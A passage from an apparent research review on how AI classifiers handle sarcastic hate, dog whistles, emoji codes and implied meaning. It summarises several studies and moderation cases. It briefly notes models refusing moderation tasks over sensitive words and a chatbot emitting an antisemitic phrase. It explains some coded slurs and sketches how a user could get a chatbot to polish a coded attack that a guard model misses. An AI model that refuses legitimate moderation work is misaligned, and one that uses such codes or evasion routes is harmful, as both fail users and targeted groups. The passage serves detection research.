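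Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, sort implied hate by the information a classifier needs:

- Shallow comments have an intent that is easy to identify from the surface. Their example tells Black people to return to the cotton fields, which contains no slur but alludes to slavery in a way most readers recognise.
- Targeted comments depend on facts about a person, place or event. "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea" looks like nonsense until the reader connects it with enslaved people whom crews threw overboard.
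- Context-dependent comments need the circumstances. "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that" could be admiring or could mock a woman's body or clothes.

Wang and colleagues built a system that first predicts a comment's type and then chooses a method. A small model handles shallow comments. For targeted comments, a language model explains the references before a classifier labels the comment. For context-dependent comments, a set of language model agents infers the missing background. The researchers report better results than existing methods on four datasets.

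Much sarcasm belongs in the context-dependent group, where the method seems riskiest. A model that has to supply its own context can just as easily generate one that makes "brave" a sneer as one that makes it sincere. If it tends to generate the hostile version, it will produce false alarms like those that were so common in SarcasTraps. A chatbot operator can often avoid the guesswork by giving the classifier the conversation, as with the reply about the job.

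### Training detectors to recognise irony

One remedy for classifiers missing sarcastic hate is to teach them about sarcasm. In *Sarcasm and Implicitness in Abusive Language Detection*, Frenda fine-tuned Italian language models on hate detection and irony detection together. Because both tasks adjust the same model, what it learns about irony can affect how it classifies hate. The combined training significantly improved hate detection in tweets.

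An irony-aware classifier still has to tell hostile irony from harmless irony, which is hard because sarcastic posts are often hostile. In *The unbearable hurtfulness of sarcasm*, Frenda, Cignarella and colleagues consistently found hurtful language in a collection of sarcastic Italian tweets, and adding information about this language helped a model detect sarcasm. In their error analysis, they also found that hostility triggered ironic and sarcastic interpretations. The language models tested on SarcasTraps may have made the reverse association, treating sarcasm as a sign of hostility.

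Training on sarcasm can also make a classifier miss more implied hate. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, trained a classifier first on sarcastic Reddit comments and then on hate speech. On ETHOS, a set of 998 comments that mixes explicit and implied hate, the sarcasm training increased recall by 9.7%. On the implicitly hateful tweets from Latent Hatred, it improved precision but reduced recall by 7.4%. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that sarcasm training strengthens recognition of implicit hate, but the fall in recall is hard to reconcile with that. They themselves suggest that the classifier had become more conservative.

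The choice of sarcastic comments may be part of the reason. Cabrera and colleagues kept only those with more than ten upvotes and no downvotes, to get more ambiguous but non-hateful language. A classifier that learns sarcasm from popular, harmless comments could treat it as a sign of safety. Developers would do better to train on all four of the SarcasTraps groups, so that the classifier doesn't associate sarcasm with either hate or its absence, though this would take far more than 479 entries.

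### Irony as deliberate cover

ElSherief and colleagues state that online hate groups commonly use irony to mask their hatred and extremism, and they cite Tom Dreisbach's 2021 report on how extremists weaponise irony. Someone who can pass off a post as a joke has the deniability that Camp describes. Frenda argues that irony reduces the social consequences of insulting someone, and that people are more likely to accept and share funny messages, which spreads the abuse further.

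In one tweet in the Latent Hatred collection, the writer pretends to be appalled: "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". According to ElSherief and colleagues, in the context of one hate group this discredits Disney for supposedly hiring only non-citizens or, really, non-whites. Someone who didn't know who posted it could take it for an ordinary complaint about jobs going abroad, and a classifier that receives only the text doesn't have that information.

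It is less clear how often hate groups use irony this way. Before the researchers enlarged the collection, irony was the main type in only 134 of 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets, or about 3%. The tweets came from each movement's most followed accounts between 2015 and 2017, and private channels may differ. Each tweet had a single label, so the count may not include irony that accompanied a grievance or a stereotype. Still, the figure doesn't support the idea that these groups usually disguised their hate as irony on Twitter.

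Intent is also hard to establish from posts. Someone who finds a cruel joke funny may write the same tweet as someone following a plan to evade moderators. A group's instructions to its members would be much better evidence that people are using humour deliberately as cover than even a large set of labelled tweets.

### What counts as a correct label

Researchers can count a miss only if they know the post was hateful, and people often disagree about sarcastic posts. The three SarcasTraps labellers first worked independently. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

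Alpha is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. About 42% of the final entries are sarcastic, so two people assigning labels at random in that proportion would disagree on 49% of them (2 × 0.42 × 0.58). An alpha of 0.659 means real pairs of labellers disagreed about a third as often, on roughly 17% of entries. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so the labellers must have split on about a quarter of the entries. The same calculation for hate gives about 18%.

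That 18% would be around 88 entries. If they were spread evenly, about 37 would be sarcastic, and disputed labels could explain at most about half of GPT-4.1's 76 errors on sarcastic entries. But hate is probably harder to judge when the writer is being sarcastic, so most of the disputes may have been over sarcastic entries. Metin and Keküllüoğlu do not report agreement on hate separately for plain and sarcastic entries, so it is unclear how many of the model's errors matched one labeller's reading.

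The labellers then discussed their disagreements, settling all but five by consensus and those five by majority vote. Two of the three labellers were Metin and Keküllüoğlu themselves. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but it can also lead people to adopt the view of whoever argues best. The final labels reflect what three informed people could agree on after discussion, and an ordinary reader who sees the post once may well take it differently.

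Other collections have the same difficulty. In Latent Hatred, three online workers labelled each tweet as explicitly hateful, implicitly hateful or not hateful, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. When the researchers asked online workers to identify the type of implied hate, agreement was below 30%, so the researchers trained three research assistants instead. Even the trained assistants reached only moderate agreement (0.61 at first and 0.55 in a later check, on a scale similar to alpha).

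The labels are still useful. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 12% of plain entries and 38% of sarcastic ones, and it would take a great many doubtful labels to account for that difference. But because some labels are doubtful, a perfect score is not a sensible target. Researchers could report results separately for the entries on which all the labellers agreed from the start. A miss on one of those is more clearly an error, since the classifier's answer on a disputed entry may match a defensible reading.

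### From forum posts to chatbot replies

The SarcasTraps figures are rough. GPT-4.1's recall of 82% is based on 94 hateful sarcastic entries, so it has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The entries concern only Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and immigrants and refugees. Metin and Keküllüoğlu looked for them under titles where hostility seemed likely, and often extracted the relevant sentence from a longer entry, so a classifier did not have to find it.

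The researchers were looking for sarcastic hate, so their collection cannot show how common it is. GPT-4.1's precision would be lower on a site where hate was rarer. If 5 of every 100 sarcastic posts were hateful, then at the rates in the table GPT-4.1 would catch 4 of the 5 and flag 52 of the 95 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Harmless sarcasm about football or the weather would probably cause fewer false alarms than sarcasm about refugees.

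GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 are also older than the best models available at the end of 2026, and newer ones may separate the two kinds of sarcasm better. GPT-5.4-mini's results on Reddit don't show whether they do, because the posts and the definition of harm were different. None of these experiments included a guard model.

The findings apply most directly to chatbots when a user asks for help writing a post. A request for a "funny" comment about Syrians at the beach could produce text much like the Ekşi Sözlük entry, and a small fine-tuned classifier would probably miss it for the same reasons. But the classifier may have an advantage here, because the user can state openly in the request what the post only implies.

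This evidence applies less directly to a chatbot's sneers at its user, since they usually have nothing to do with the user's ethnicity or religion. The false alarms may be more relevant to chatbots, because some operators give them a sarcastic personality and many users ask for satire. A language model that treats sarcasm as a warning sign would block a good deal of harmless humour in both cases.

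## Coded words and dog whistles in real posts

Sarcasm and coded speech both hide hostility in harmless words. A reader who knows the situation can usually work out what a sarcastic remark means, but a coded word depends on a convention within a group, and a reader who hasn't learned that convention cannot work it out from the sentence.

*ToxiFrench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting toxic French, includes a post that translates as "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes". In some French online circles, writers get past filters by using "Swedes" as a mocking stand-in for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini explained the post as a price comparison. Nothing in the post suggests a coded meaning, and *ToxiFrench* acknowledges that a human labeller who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake.

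### Overt and covert dog whistles

A dog whistle is an expression that sounds ordinary to most readers but has a second, often hateful, meaning for some. The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2018) argues in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* that the term covers two quite different things.

An overt dog whistle is a coded message that its intended audience recognises. In his 2003 State of the Union speech, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary political rhetoric, but fundamentalist Christians knew the phrase as one about the power of Christ. (The example also shows that a dog whistle need not be hateful.)

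A covert dog whistle influences people who do not notice it. Saul describes an experiment in which researchers asked one group whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programs. Another group got the same question about "violent inner city criminals". With "inner city" added, people who held negative stereotypes of Black people were more likely to choose prisons, and people with liberal racial attitudes were less likely to. Without it, racial attitudes were unrelated to the answers.

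Covert dog whistles tend to stop working once people notice them. A 1988 campaign advertisement for George H. W. Bush never mentioned race but showed a photograph of Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on leave. Racially resentful voters were more likely to favour Bush the more they saw of the advertisement, but this link began to weaken after Jesse Jackson called it racist. *A Simple Theory of Overt and Covert Dogwhistles* (2023) agrees with Saul that overt and covert dog whistles differ, but rejects her explanation of the difference.

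The distinction between overt and covert dog whistles matters for moderation because only the overt kind has a hidden message that a glossary could translate. "Inner city" made readers' existing attitudes count for more, which moved different readers in opposite directions. Saul cites evidence that even talk of "government spending" has acquired a similar effect in the United States. A classifier that flagged that phrase would flag most arguments about the budget, so covert dog whistles are probably a poor target for safety classifiers.

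### How a phrase signals allegiance

The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready explain dog whistles through the speaker's persona, the kind of person he presents himself as. McCready (2020), in *dogwhistles. ideology and trust*, describes two types. One of the two, the "identifying" dog whistle, covertly signals the persona and does nothing else. Bush's phrase fits this type if fundamentalists learned from it only that he was one of them.

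An "enriching" dog whistle also changes the message, but only for listeners who have recognised the speaker's persona. When a politician attacks "the cosmopolitan elite", many people hear a complaint about well-travelled snobs. Someone who takes the speaker for an antisemite can infer that "cosmopolitan" means Jewish. If challenged, the speaker can claim to have meant only the literal meaning, as with the insinuations that Camp describes.

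Henderson and McCready argue in *Signaling without Saying* that dog whistles are not standard Gricean implicatures. They mainly convey social meaning, the sort of information listeners get about a speaker from an accent. On this account, a classifier would often need information about who wrote a post and where it was posted. For example, "cosmopolitan" deserves more suspicion on a white supremacist forum than in a travel magazine.

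### What GPT-3 knew and what Perspective scored

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) was the first large computational study of dog whistles. Its glossary contains 340 English terms, mostly American, drawn from academic work, news coverage and community wikis. Of these, 193 belong to formal or offline language, such as politicians' speeches, and 147 to informal online language.

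They then asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, what the terms meant. They tried 480 terms and variants with 12 prompts each, varying whether the prompt defined "dog whistle" and whether it asked what the term "secretly" meant. One of the researchers judged all 5,760 answers. The table gives the share that contained the covert meaning:

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
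| Definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 had evidently learned a good deal about dog whistles that it did not use unless the prompt called for it. A safety classifier may therefore miss a code it has learned because it is not set up to check for coded language. However, every term in this test was a real dog whistle, so the test could not reveal false alarms.

GPT-3 answered correctly 29.4% of the time for online codes and 56.0% of the time for formal ones. The gap was wider when Mendelsohn and colleagues asked it for examples of dog whistles, and it produced 69.4% of the formal terms in the glossary and 12.9% of the online ones. It was also much worse at explaining transphobic terms than racist ones, perhaps because many of the transphobic terms were recent or used emoji.

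The researchers also gave GPT-4 five real passages and asked it to identify the dog whistle in each. It got both the term and its meaning right in two. In another, it correctly concluded that the message was white supremacist, but it based this on an unrelated hand sign instead of the actual code, a pun on a Nazi slogan. A moderator who checked only the verdict would have counted that answer as correct.

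One test of Perspective used 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, with each gap filled by a slur, a dog whistle or a standard group name. Of the 7,665 resulting sentences, Perspective scored those with dog whistles as less toxic on average than those with slurs or standard group names. This held for racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms.

Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that dog whistles readily evade Perspective. Dog whistles clearly lowered the average score, but that doesn't show how many sentences fell below the threshold an operator would use. The result is also less surprising given that Perspective relied heavily on the names of groups in HatemojiCheck, and replacing the name removes that cue. These sentences were still openly hostile to somebody, but people often put dog whistles into sentences that sound mild throughout, which would be harder to catch.

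### Telling coded from ordinary uses

Most dog whistles are also ordinary words, so a moderation system has to decide which uses are coded. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two ways.

They first assembled 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. Of the other half, 25 used a listed word innocently and 25 contained no listed word. Language models had to decide whether a dog whistle was present, pick it out and define it. For comparison, 62 online workers did the same task, choosing terms and definitions from a list of options. These are the F1 scores for the workers, for GPT-4 without worked examples and for Google's Gemini with some:

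| | Online workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one present? | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Which words? | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| What does it mean? | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The workers did badly. A program that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of 0.67, though only 50% accuracy compared with the workers' 67%. If developers hire general online workers to label coded hate, much of it will probably be labelled harmless, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to treat it as harmless too.

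GPT-4's scores fell from 0.86 to 0.37 as the questions became more demanding. Kruk and colleagues found that models often detected a dog whistle but identified another provocative phrase in the sentence as the dog whistle. Such a model would do much worse on a post with a calm tone.

For the second test, they told the model which term to look for and what it secretly meant, and had it sort about ten sentences containing the term into coded and ordinary uses. They asked GPT-4 the same question several times and kept only the answers that never changed. Its precision on coded uses reached 96.2%, but recall fell as a result. Gemini and Mixtral sometimes refused to answer because the sentences contained sensitive words, which is a drawback for content moderation.

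Kruk and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on more than 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained a listed term, and kept 16,550 as coded. When they checked 400 of these by hand, precision was 85.3%. Some errors were terms used with a hidden meaning that the glossary didn't list. Most of the others came from people discussing or criticising a prejudice. For example, the dataset includes a congresswoman's warning that Muslims saw the "terrorist campaign" as a war on Islam, alongside passages from the people she was objecting to.

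### Finding codes that nobody has listed

Both studies started from a list of codes. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, tested whether software could find codes missing from such a list. They gave each method a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that appeared in it, then scored how well the method found the rest. They used F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because a person would have to check every suggestion.

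The existing methods looked for words that appear in similar contexts to the known codes. Sasse and colleagues built a system called EarShot, which finds whole posts that resemble those containing known codes. It then either asks a language model to list the dog whistles in them, or filters the posts with a classifier and extracts their keywords. The best scores were:

| Posts | Older methods | EarShot |
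|---|---|---|
| Reddit, every post containing a code | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Gab, a site popular with the far right | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Twitter, mostly harmless posts | 0.02 | 0.05 |

EarShot's Twitter score came from a cautious setting that found only 1.5% of the codes. When Sasse and colleagues asked a small Llama model to list codes directly, it found 60% of them, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions was on the list. A human reviewer would have had to reject about 105 terms for each one worth keeping. (A few of those might have been genuine codes that the glossary lacked.)

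None of the methods found the emoji codes, and they tended to miss recent terms and phrases with many innocent uses. The test may have been too easy, because the "unknown" codes came from a published glossary and the language models' training data could have included information about them. The language models in EarShot were small, though, and larger ones might do better.

### Learning a code from examples

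Several posts often reveal a coded meaning that a single post may not. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the in-group language of two extremist forums, the white supremacist site Stormfront and the misogynistic site Incels. They asked Llama 3.3 to define terms and had specialists in these groups' rhetoric check the answers. The model correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms when given only the term and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given ten example posts and instructions that named the forum and its ideology.

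Terms on Incels are unusually easy to guess because members build many of them from the same few word parts. All seven models that de Kock and colleagues tested did worse on Stormfront, where the best F1 for recognising in-group terms was 0.64, compared with 0.80 on Incels. Example posts raised recall but lowered precision. The result is still promising for operators because, once somebody suspects a term, they could give a classifier recent examples of it instead of waiting for a developer to retrain it.

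Few results on coded hate cover the newest models. The closest recent test, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), asked models including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 to detect coded language in Chinese online reviews. Gemini had the highest recall but lower precision, and DeepSeek had the best F1. Hateful codes may be harder to detect than coded language in reviews, since their users have more reason to hide them, or easier, since journalists and researchers write about them.

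### Algospeak and emoji codes

Algospeak means respelling or replacing words to avoid automated moderation. Writers swap letters, use a word that sounds similar, or invent a euphemism. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on how linguists could contribute to hate speech research, notes that people also use algospeak just to discuss sensitive topics. Much algospeak mainly tests a classifier's vocabulary, as do the emoji that replace words in HatemojiCheck.

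Disguising a word can also make it harder for readers to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this with 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation in English, disguised to five different degrees. As the disguise increased, seven language models detected less of the misinformation, and understanding of the disguised terms also fell. The study used language models in place of human readers, so the trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood may differ for people. It should also be weaker for groups that already share the code, since their members don't have to work out each spelling.

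Emoji can serve as codes in the same way, and a recent case shows how a large platform handles them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on two posts from May 2025 that used a monkey emoji to refer to Black people. Meta's hateful conduct policy bans comparing people to animals because of their race, "in written or visual form", and Meta's internal guidance lists the monkey emoji as a possible example. According to the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta's systems nevertheless left both posts up:

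- A Brazilian video joked about football clubs fighting over a monkey, with the emoji as its caption. Meta's classifier considered it and found no violation.
- A comment under an Irish video against racism looked forward to having "fun" with the monkeys in the street. The classifier could not confidently tell that the comment was in English, so it took no action.

Users reported both posts, and human reviewers upheld the decision to leave them up. Meta removed them only after the Board took the cases.

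The classifier and reviewers had a list, but they also had to connect the emoji with Brazilian footballers in one case and with the video above the comment in the other. Meta told the Board that it does not treat any emoji as a violation on its own, and that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. It has also added language models as a second check, but mainly on content already flagged for removal. Used this way, they can prevent the removal of harmless posts but can't catch hateful posts that the first classifier didn't flag.

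The Oversight Board told Meta to audit its training data and keep adding new hateful uses of emoji in all languages, but did not ask for a ban on the monkey emoji. Most of the popular posts it examined containing that emoji were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions of Black people, some users meant the emoji as an insult, some were condemning racism, and others, apparently Black themselves, were joking.

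### Why lists date and catch innocent speakers

A dog whistle is useful only while insiders recognise it and most outsiders don't. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes this as a life cycle. Publicity can end a dog whistle's usefulness, as happened with Willie Horton's name. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that very conservative speakers used the name in congressional speeches in 1988, but after people called the advertisement about him racist, the typical speaker using it was soon more liberal. A filter that still treated the name as a racist signal would mostly catch critics and historians.

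Publishing a list of coded terms helps moderators, but people who use the codes can also read it to learn which ones to replace. Old terms can also shift to new targets. Kruk and colleagues found Reddit users applying "terrorists" to liberals, while the glossary listed it as a code for Muslims. People who read the forums where new codes appear therefore need to keep adding and removing terms.

Even an up-to-date list would flag many innocent people, because most terms in the glossary also have harmless meanings, which may well be more common than the coded ones. GPT-4 classified only about one in six of the passages that Kruk and colleagues gave it as coded. The true share may be higher because GPT-4 missed some coded uses, but these passages came from controversial Reddit communities and from Congress, and the share would be far lower on a cooking site.

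Some dog whistles are terms that people can't avoid using. Oxford University Press' *Dogwhistles* (2024) points out that George Soros's name is a common antisemitic dog whistle, but he is also a real person whose work people may want to discuss. Other terms began with the group they now target. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of *goy*, a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person that antisemites have adopted as a signal to one another. A filter on that word would block Jewish users' posts as well as antisemites'. People living under authoritarian governments also use coded language to stay safe, and a good detector of such language could expose them.

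People sometimes disagree about what a phrase means. In 2024 the Oversight Board considered three Facebook posts containing "from the river to the sea". According to The Irish Times' *Meta's Oversight Board says 'from the river to the sea' posts not always hate speech* (2024), the Board noted that the phrase appears in Palestinian protests, the 2017 Hamas charter and the 1977 platform of Israel's Likud party. Axios' *Meta oversight board rules pro-Palestinian phrase not hate speech violation* (2024) reports that the Board found signs of solidarity with Palestinians in the posts and no call for violence or exclusion. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave them up.

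### When a chatbot might write in code

All these experiments used human posts or sentences that researchers wrote. The findings would matter for a chatbot's own remarks only if the model had learned coded language from its training text and used it without being asked.

AI models could plausibly learn coded words. GPT-3 could explain many of them, though Mendelsohn and colleagues could not tell whether it had learned them from extremists or from articles exposing them. A model trained mostly on exposés may associate a code with criticism of it. De Kock and colleagues note that developers typically remove toxic text before training. This makes a model less likely to produce extremist codes, but it may also make a classifier built from that model less able to recognise them.

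There is much less evidence about whether models use dog whistles unprompted. GPT-3 listed them because researchers asked it to, so its list is weak evidence of what it would write in an answer about banking. Deployed chatbots can produce coded language, as xAI's Grok did with an antisemitic phrase, but one chatbot's behaviour doesn't show how common this is. Researchers could measure it by putting ordinary political questions to several models, searching the replies for listed terms, and having specialists judge which uses were coded. They would need to count innocent uses too, since any model that discusses finance will mention bankers.

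A model could also pass on a dog whistle unintentionally. Saul observes that television reporters inadvertently spread the effect of the Willie Horton advertisement by replaying it in stories about negative campaigning. A chatbot that repeats a slanted phrase from the news could similarly spread its effect to millions of users.

A chatbot can help write a coded attack without recognizing the code if the user supplies the coded word. Someone could ask it to improve the grammar of a post complaining about "Swedes", used as code for North Africans. The chatbot would misread the post as being about Scandinavians and return a better-written attack on North Africans. A guard model built from a similar language model would probably pass the reply, because it is likely to miss the code too.

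## Tests of whether language models understand implied meaning

A guard model can catch an unfamiliar veiled insult only if the language model it is built on can infer what the words imply. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022), an early study of this ability, pointed out that the standard benchmarks for language models hardly tested it. Researchers have since written many tests, mostly using harmless conversations. Models have improved so quickly that a score is hard to interpret without the model's release date.

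### What a test item looks like

A typical item describes a scene, quotes a remark and offers several interpretations. In an example from *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model has to choose what the guest means from five options: the host should wear a jacket, the host has done something cruel, the host should close the window, the guest is offering to turn on the heater, or the guest simply wants to know whether the host is cold.

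The best answer is a request to close the window. The open window suggests that the guest is cold, and a timid person might well hint at this instead of asking. The last option is only the literal meaning. A guest would be unlikely to offer to adjust someone else's heater, and nothing in the scene is cruel.

Each wrong option would fit the same question in a different scene. If the host had just evicted a tenant, for example, "Don't you feel cold?" could be an accusation of cruelty. A model therefore can't succeed by learning what the question usually means. The meaning of the chatbot's reply about the job also depends on context, in this case the user's question.

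### Recognising and cancelling implicatures

In other tests, the model is given a single interpretation and judges whether it is true. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) used 271 items of this kind. In one, a person on the phone says that some places "really nail them for tax", and the model judges whether this means some places but not all. The researchers then added a remark that cancels the implied meaning, "I think they all do that now", and checked whether the model became less confident in the interpretation.

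As a control, they also hid the conversation and asked about the interpretation alone. The table shows how often people and two models accepted the implied meaning before any cancellation. The models are GPT-5.4 (March 2026), with reasoning switched on, and Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024).

| Source of the implicature | Items | People | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, hidden | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
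| "Some", implying "not all" | 46 | 100% | 83% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Newspaper articles | 31 | 90% | 84% | 45% | 94% | 71% |
| Invented dialogues | 144 | 91% | 81% | 44% | 77% | 88% |
| Real phone conversations | 50 | 78% | 44% | 20% | 60% | 64% |

Some models, including Gemma 3 27B (March 2025), matched people's perfect score on items where "some" implies "some but not all". The items from real conversations were much harder. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that they play golf near home. Among the largest models in each family, only Llama 3.3 did better on these items than the 50% expected from guessing.

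GPT-5.4 accepted 22 of the 50 interpretations, which is worse than chance, but random guessing would do that badly about one time in four. "True" was the right answer to every item before the cancellation, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored 100%. A score below 50% therefore means that the model tended to reject the interpretations. Some much smaller models scored higher, including Qwen 3 4B (April 2025), which matched the human score of 78%.

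The comparison with people is also uneven. People rated how likely each interpretation was, and they passed an item if their average rating for it was above their typical rating. Half of the items they rated included a cancellation, which lowered that typical rating. A model passed only if it rated the interpretation more likely true than false. People could therefore pass an item they rated only moderately likely, while a model that gave it the same rating would fail.

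When the implied meaning was cancelled, people became less confident in it for 92% of the real conversations. Qwen 3 14B, with reasoning on, did so for 88%, and GPT-5.4 for only 36%. But the researchers could read exact probabilities from Qwen, whereas they had to estimate GPT-5.4's confidence from ten answers. If all ten were "false" before the cancellation, its confidence could not fall and it failed the item automatically, so the 36% probably understates GPT-5.4's ability.

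A safety classifier that keeps its first interpretation would flag the job reply even when the chatbot goes on to cancel the insult.

### Answering without the sentence

Llama 3.3 scored 100% on "some but not all" interpretations when it was given no remark to interpret. This is possible because many of the interpretations are plausible without the remark. Most people, for example, would already agree that some places, but not all, tax heavily. A high score can therefore reflect a model's background knowledge, or a general tendency to answer "true", rather than any inference from the remark.

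The change in a model's score when it sees the conversation is better evidence of understanding than the score itself. GPT-5.4 rose from 44% to 81% on the invented dialogues and from 20% to 44% on the real ones, but fell from 96% to 83% on the textbook "some but not all" cases. By this measure, it made more use of the real conversations than of the textbook cases, despite its lower score on the real ones. Llama 3.3 went from 64% to 60% on the real conversations, so its above-chance score there is no evidence that it understood them.

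Prior expectations can distort safety tests in the same way, as Perspective's reaction to the names of minorities did. The opposite expectation could cause misses, because a guard model that has learned that chatbots are nearly always polite may favour the friendly interpretation of an ambiguous reply. Researchers could check for both expectations by giving the classifier the user's question with a blank reply, and then with a plainly kind one.

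### How far newer models have come

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models in November 2026. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, released earlier that year, chose the right meaning for 97% of ironic remarks in short written stories and 95% of those in dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Ten native English speakers averaged 85% on the sitcom items.

Only 20 sitcom items tested irony, and models may have seen the scripts in training, although the researchers replaced the characters' names. Even so, Gemini's scores are strong evidence against the claim that language models in general cannot understand irony. Gemini scored lower, at 86%, on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. These items come from an older collection that also supplied some of the invented dialogues on which GPT-5.4 scored 81%.

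Older and smaller models are a different matter:

| Model | Released | Irony in stories | Irony in sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 97% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 80% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 65% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 52% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 53% | 35% |

When the eight models misjudged irony in the stories, they chose the literal meaning more than 84% of the time. *VakyArth* (2026) tested five models in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam and also found that errors tended towards literal readings.

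The small models still matter because a guard model has to check every message quickly and cheaply, so developers often build it from a model of about this size. An operator could therefore run a chatbot capable of subtle irony with a classifier that misses much of it. Training a guard model on implied insults might narrow this gap, but these scores come from general models and don't measure how much such training would help.

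In an earlier comparison, results depended heavily on the model's date. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, asked 51 people and five models to sort 30 messages by whether the writer was indirectly seeking information, seeking guidance or expressing a feeling. For instance, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is a request for guidance. GPT-4o (2024) agreed with the most common human answer on 26 messages, GPT-4 (2023) on 22, Mistral 7B (2023) on 16 and Llama 2 7B (2023) on 15. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, agreed on 10, the number expected from guessing.

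Even people did not always agree on the answers, and on one message only 43% chose the most common one. The task also included no insults, so it tests whether a model can identify the general purpose of a message but not whether it can detect contempt.

No published test of implied meaning appears to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026. They would probably do at least as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash on multiple-choice irony. How well they would do on real conversations is harder to predict, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have not been evaluated on the same tests.

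### Seeing hostility that isn't there

Arai and Ren found that models also make non-literal errors, often choosing a harsher meaning than people did. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation that the younger sibling clearly couldn't cope alone.

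A classifier built from such a model would raise false alarms about kind replies. For example, a chatbot that offers to "go through that again more slowly" could be patient or condescending, and the classifier would tend to label the offer condescending. GPT-4.1's many false alarms on harmless sarcasm may have a similar cause.

On 400 hard items, people scored 88% and the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), scored 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scored 65% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 62%. These figures exaggerate the gap between models and people, because Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly for disagreement between the two. They had also kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, which more or less guaranteed a human score of 80% or higher. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

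People recovered the intended meaning of questions written as insults in close to 90% of cases. They agreed less about indirect offers and requests. This suggests that people can label veiled insults fairly reliably, at least when the scene is described as clearly as in these items.

### Polite and brooding sarcasm

In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of sarcasm are hardest for models to identify. They sorted lines of television dialogue into seven kinds of sarcasm, plus sincere lines, and had models do the same. Their example of polite sarcasm is "Wow, what an *interesting* outfit you've chosen." Brooding sarcasm hides frustration behind politeness, as when someone says they would love to stay late again because nobody needs weekends.

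The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) gave the right label when instructed to reason step by step, and when instructed instead to compare the emotion of the remark with that of the situation. The last column shows how often a trained person agreed with the majority label of four others.

| | Step by step | Comparing emotions | Trained person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | 6% | 9% | 39% |
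| Polite | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Deadpan | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Raging | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Sincere | 91% | 66% | 95% |

The two kinds with the lowest scores are also the most like an insult in polite words. However, a wrong label doesn't always mean that the model missed the sarcasm. Gao and colleagues found that uncertain models usually chose either "not sarcastic" or "deadpan", and a model that labels polite sarcasm "deadpan" has still detected sarcasm. The accuracy figures don't separate these errors, so they can't show how many polite insults the models took as sincere.

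Comparing emotions raised accuracy on polite sarcasm from 10% to 33%, but accuracy on sincere lines fell from 91% to 66%. Much of the improvement may have come from the model calling more lines sarcastic, whether or not they were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and the 2026 results on irony suggest that current models would do considerably better. Finding out whether models still do worst on polite sarcasm would require repeating the test.

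### Whether theory or longer reasoning helps

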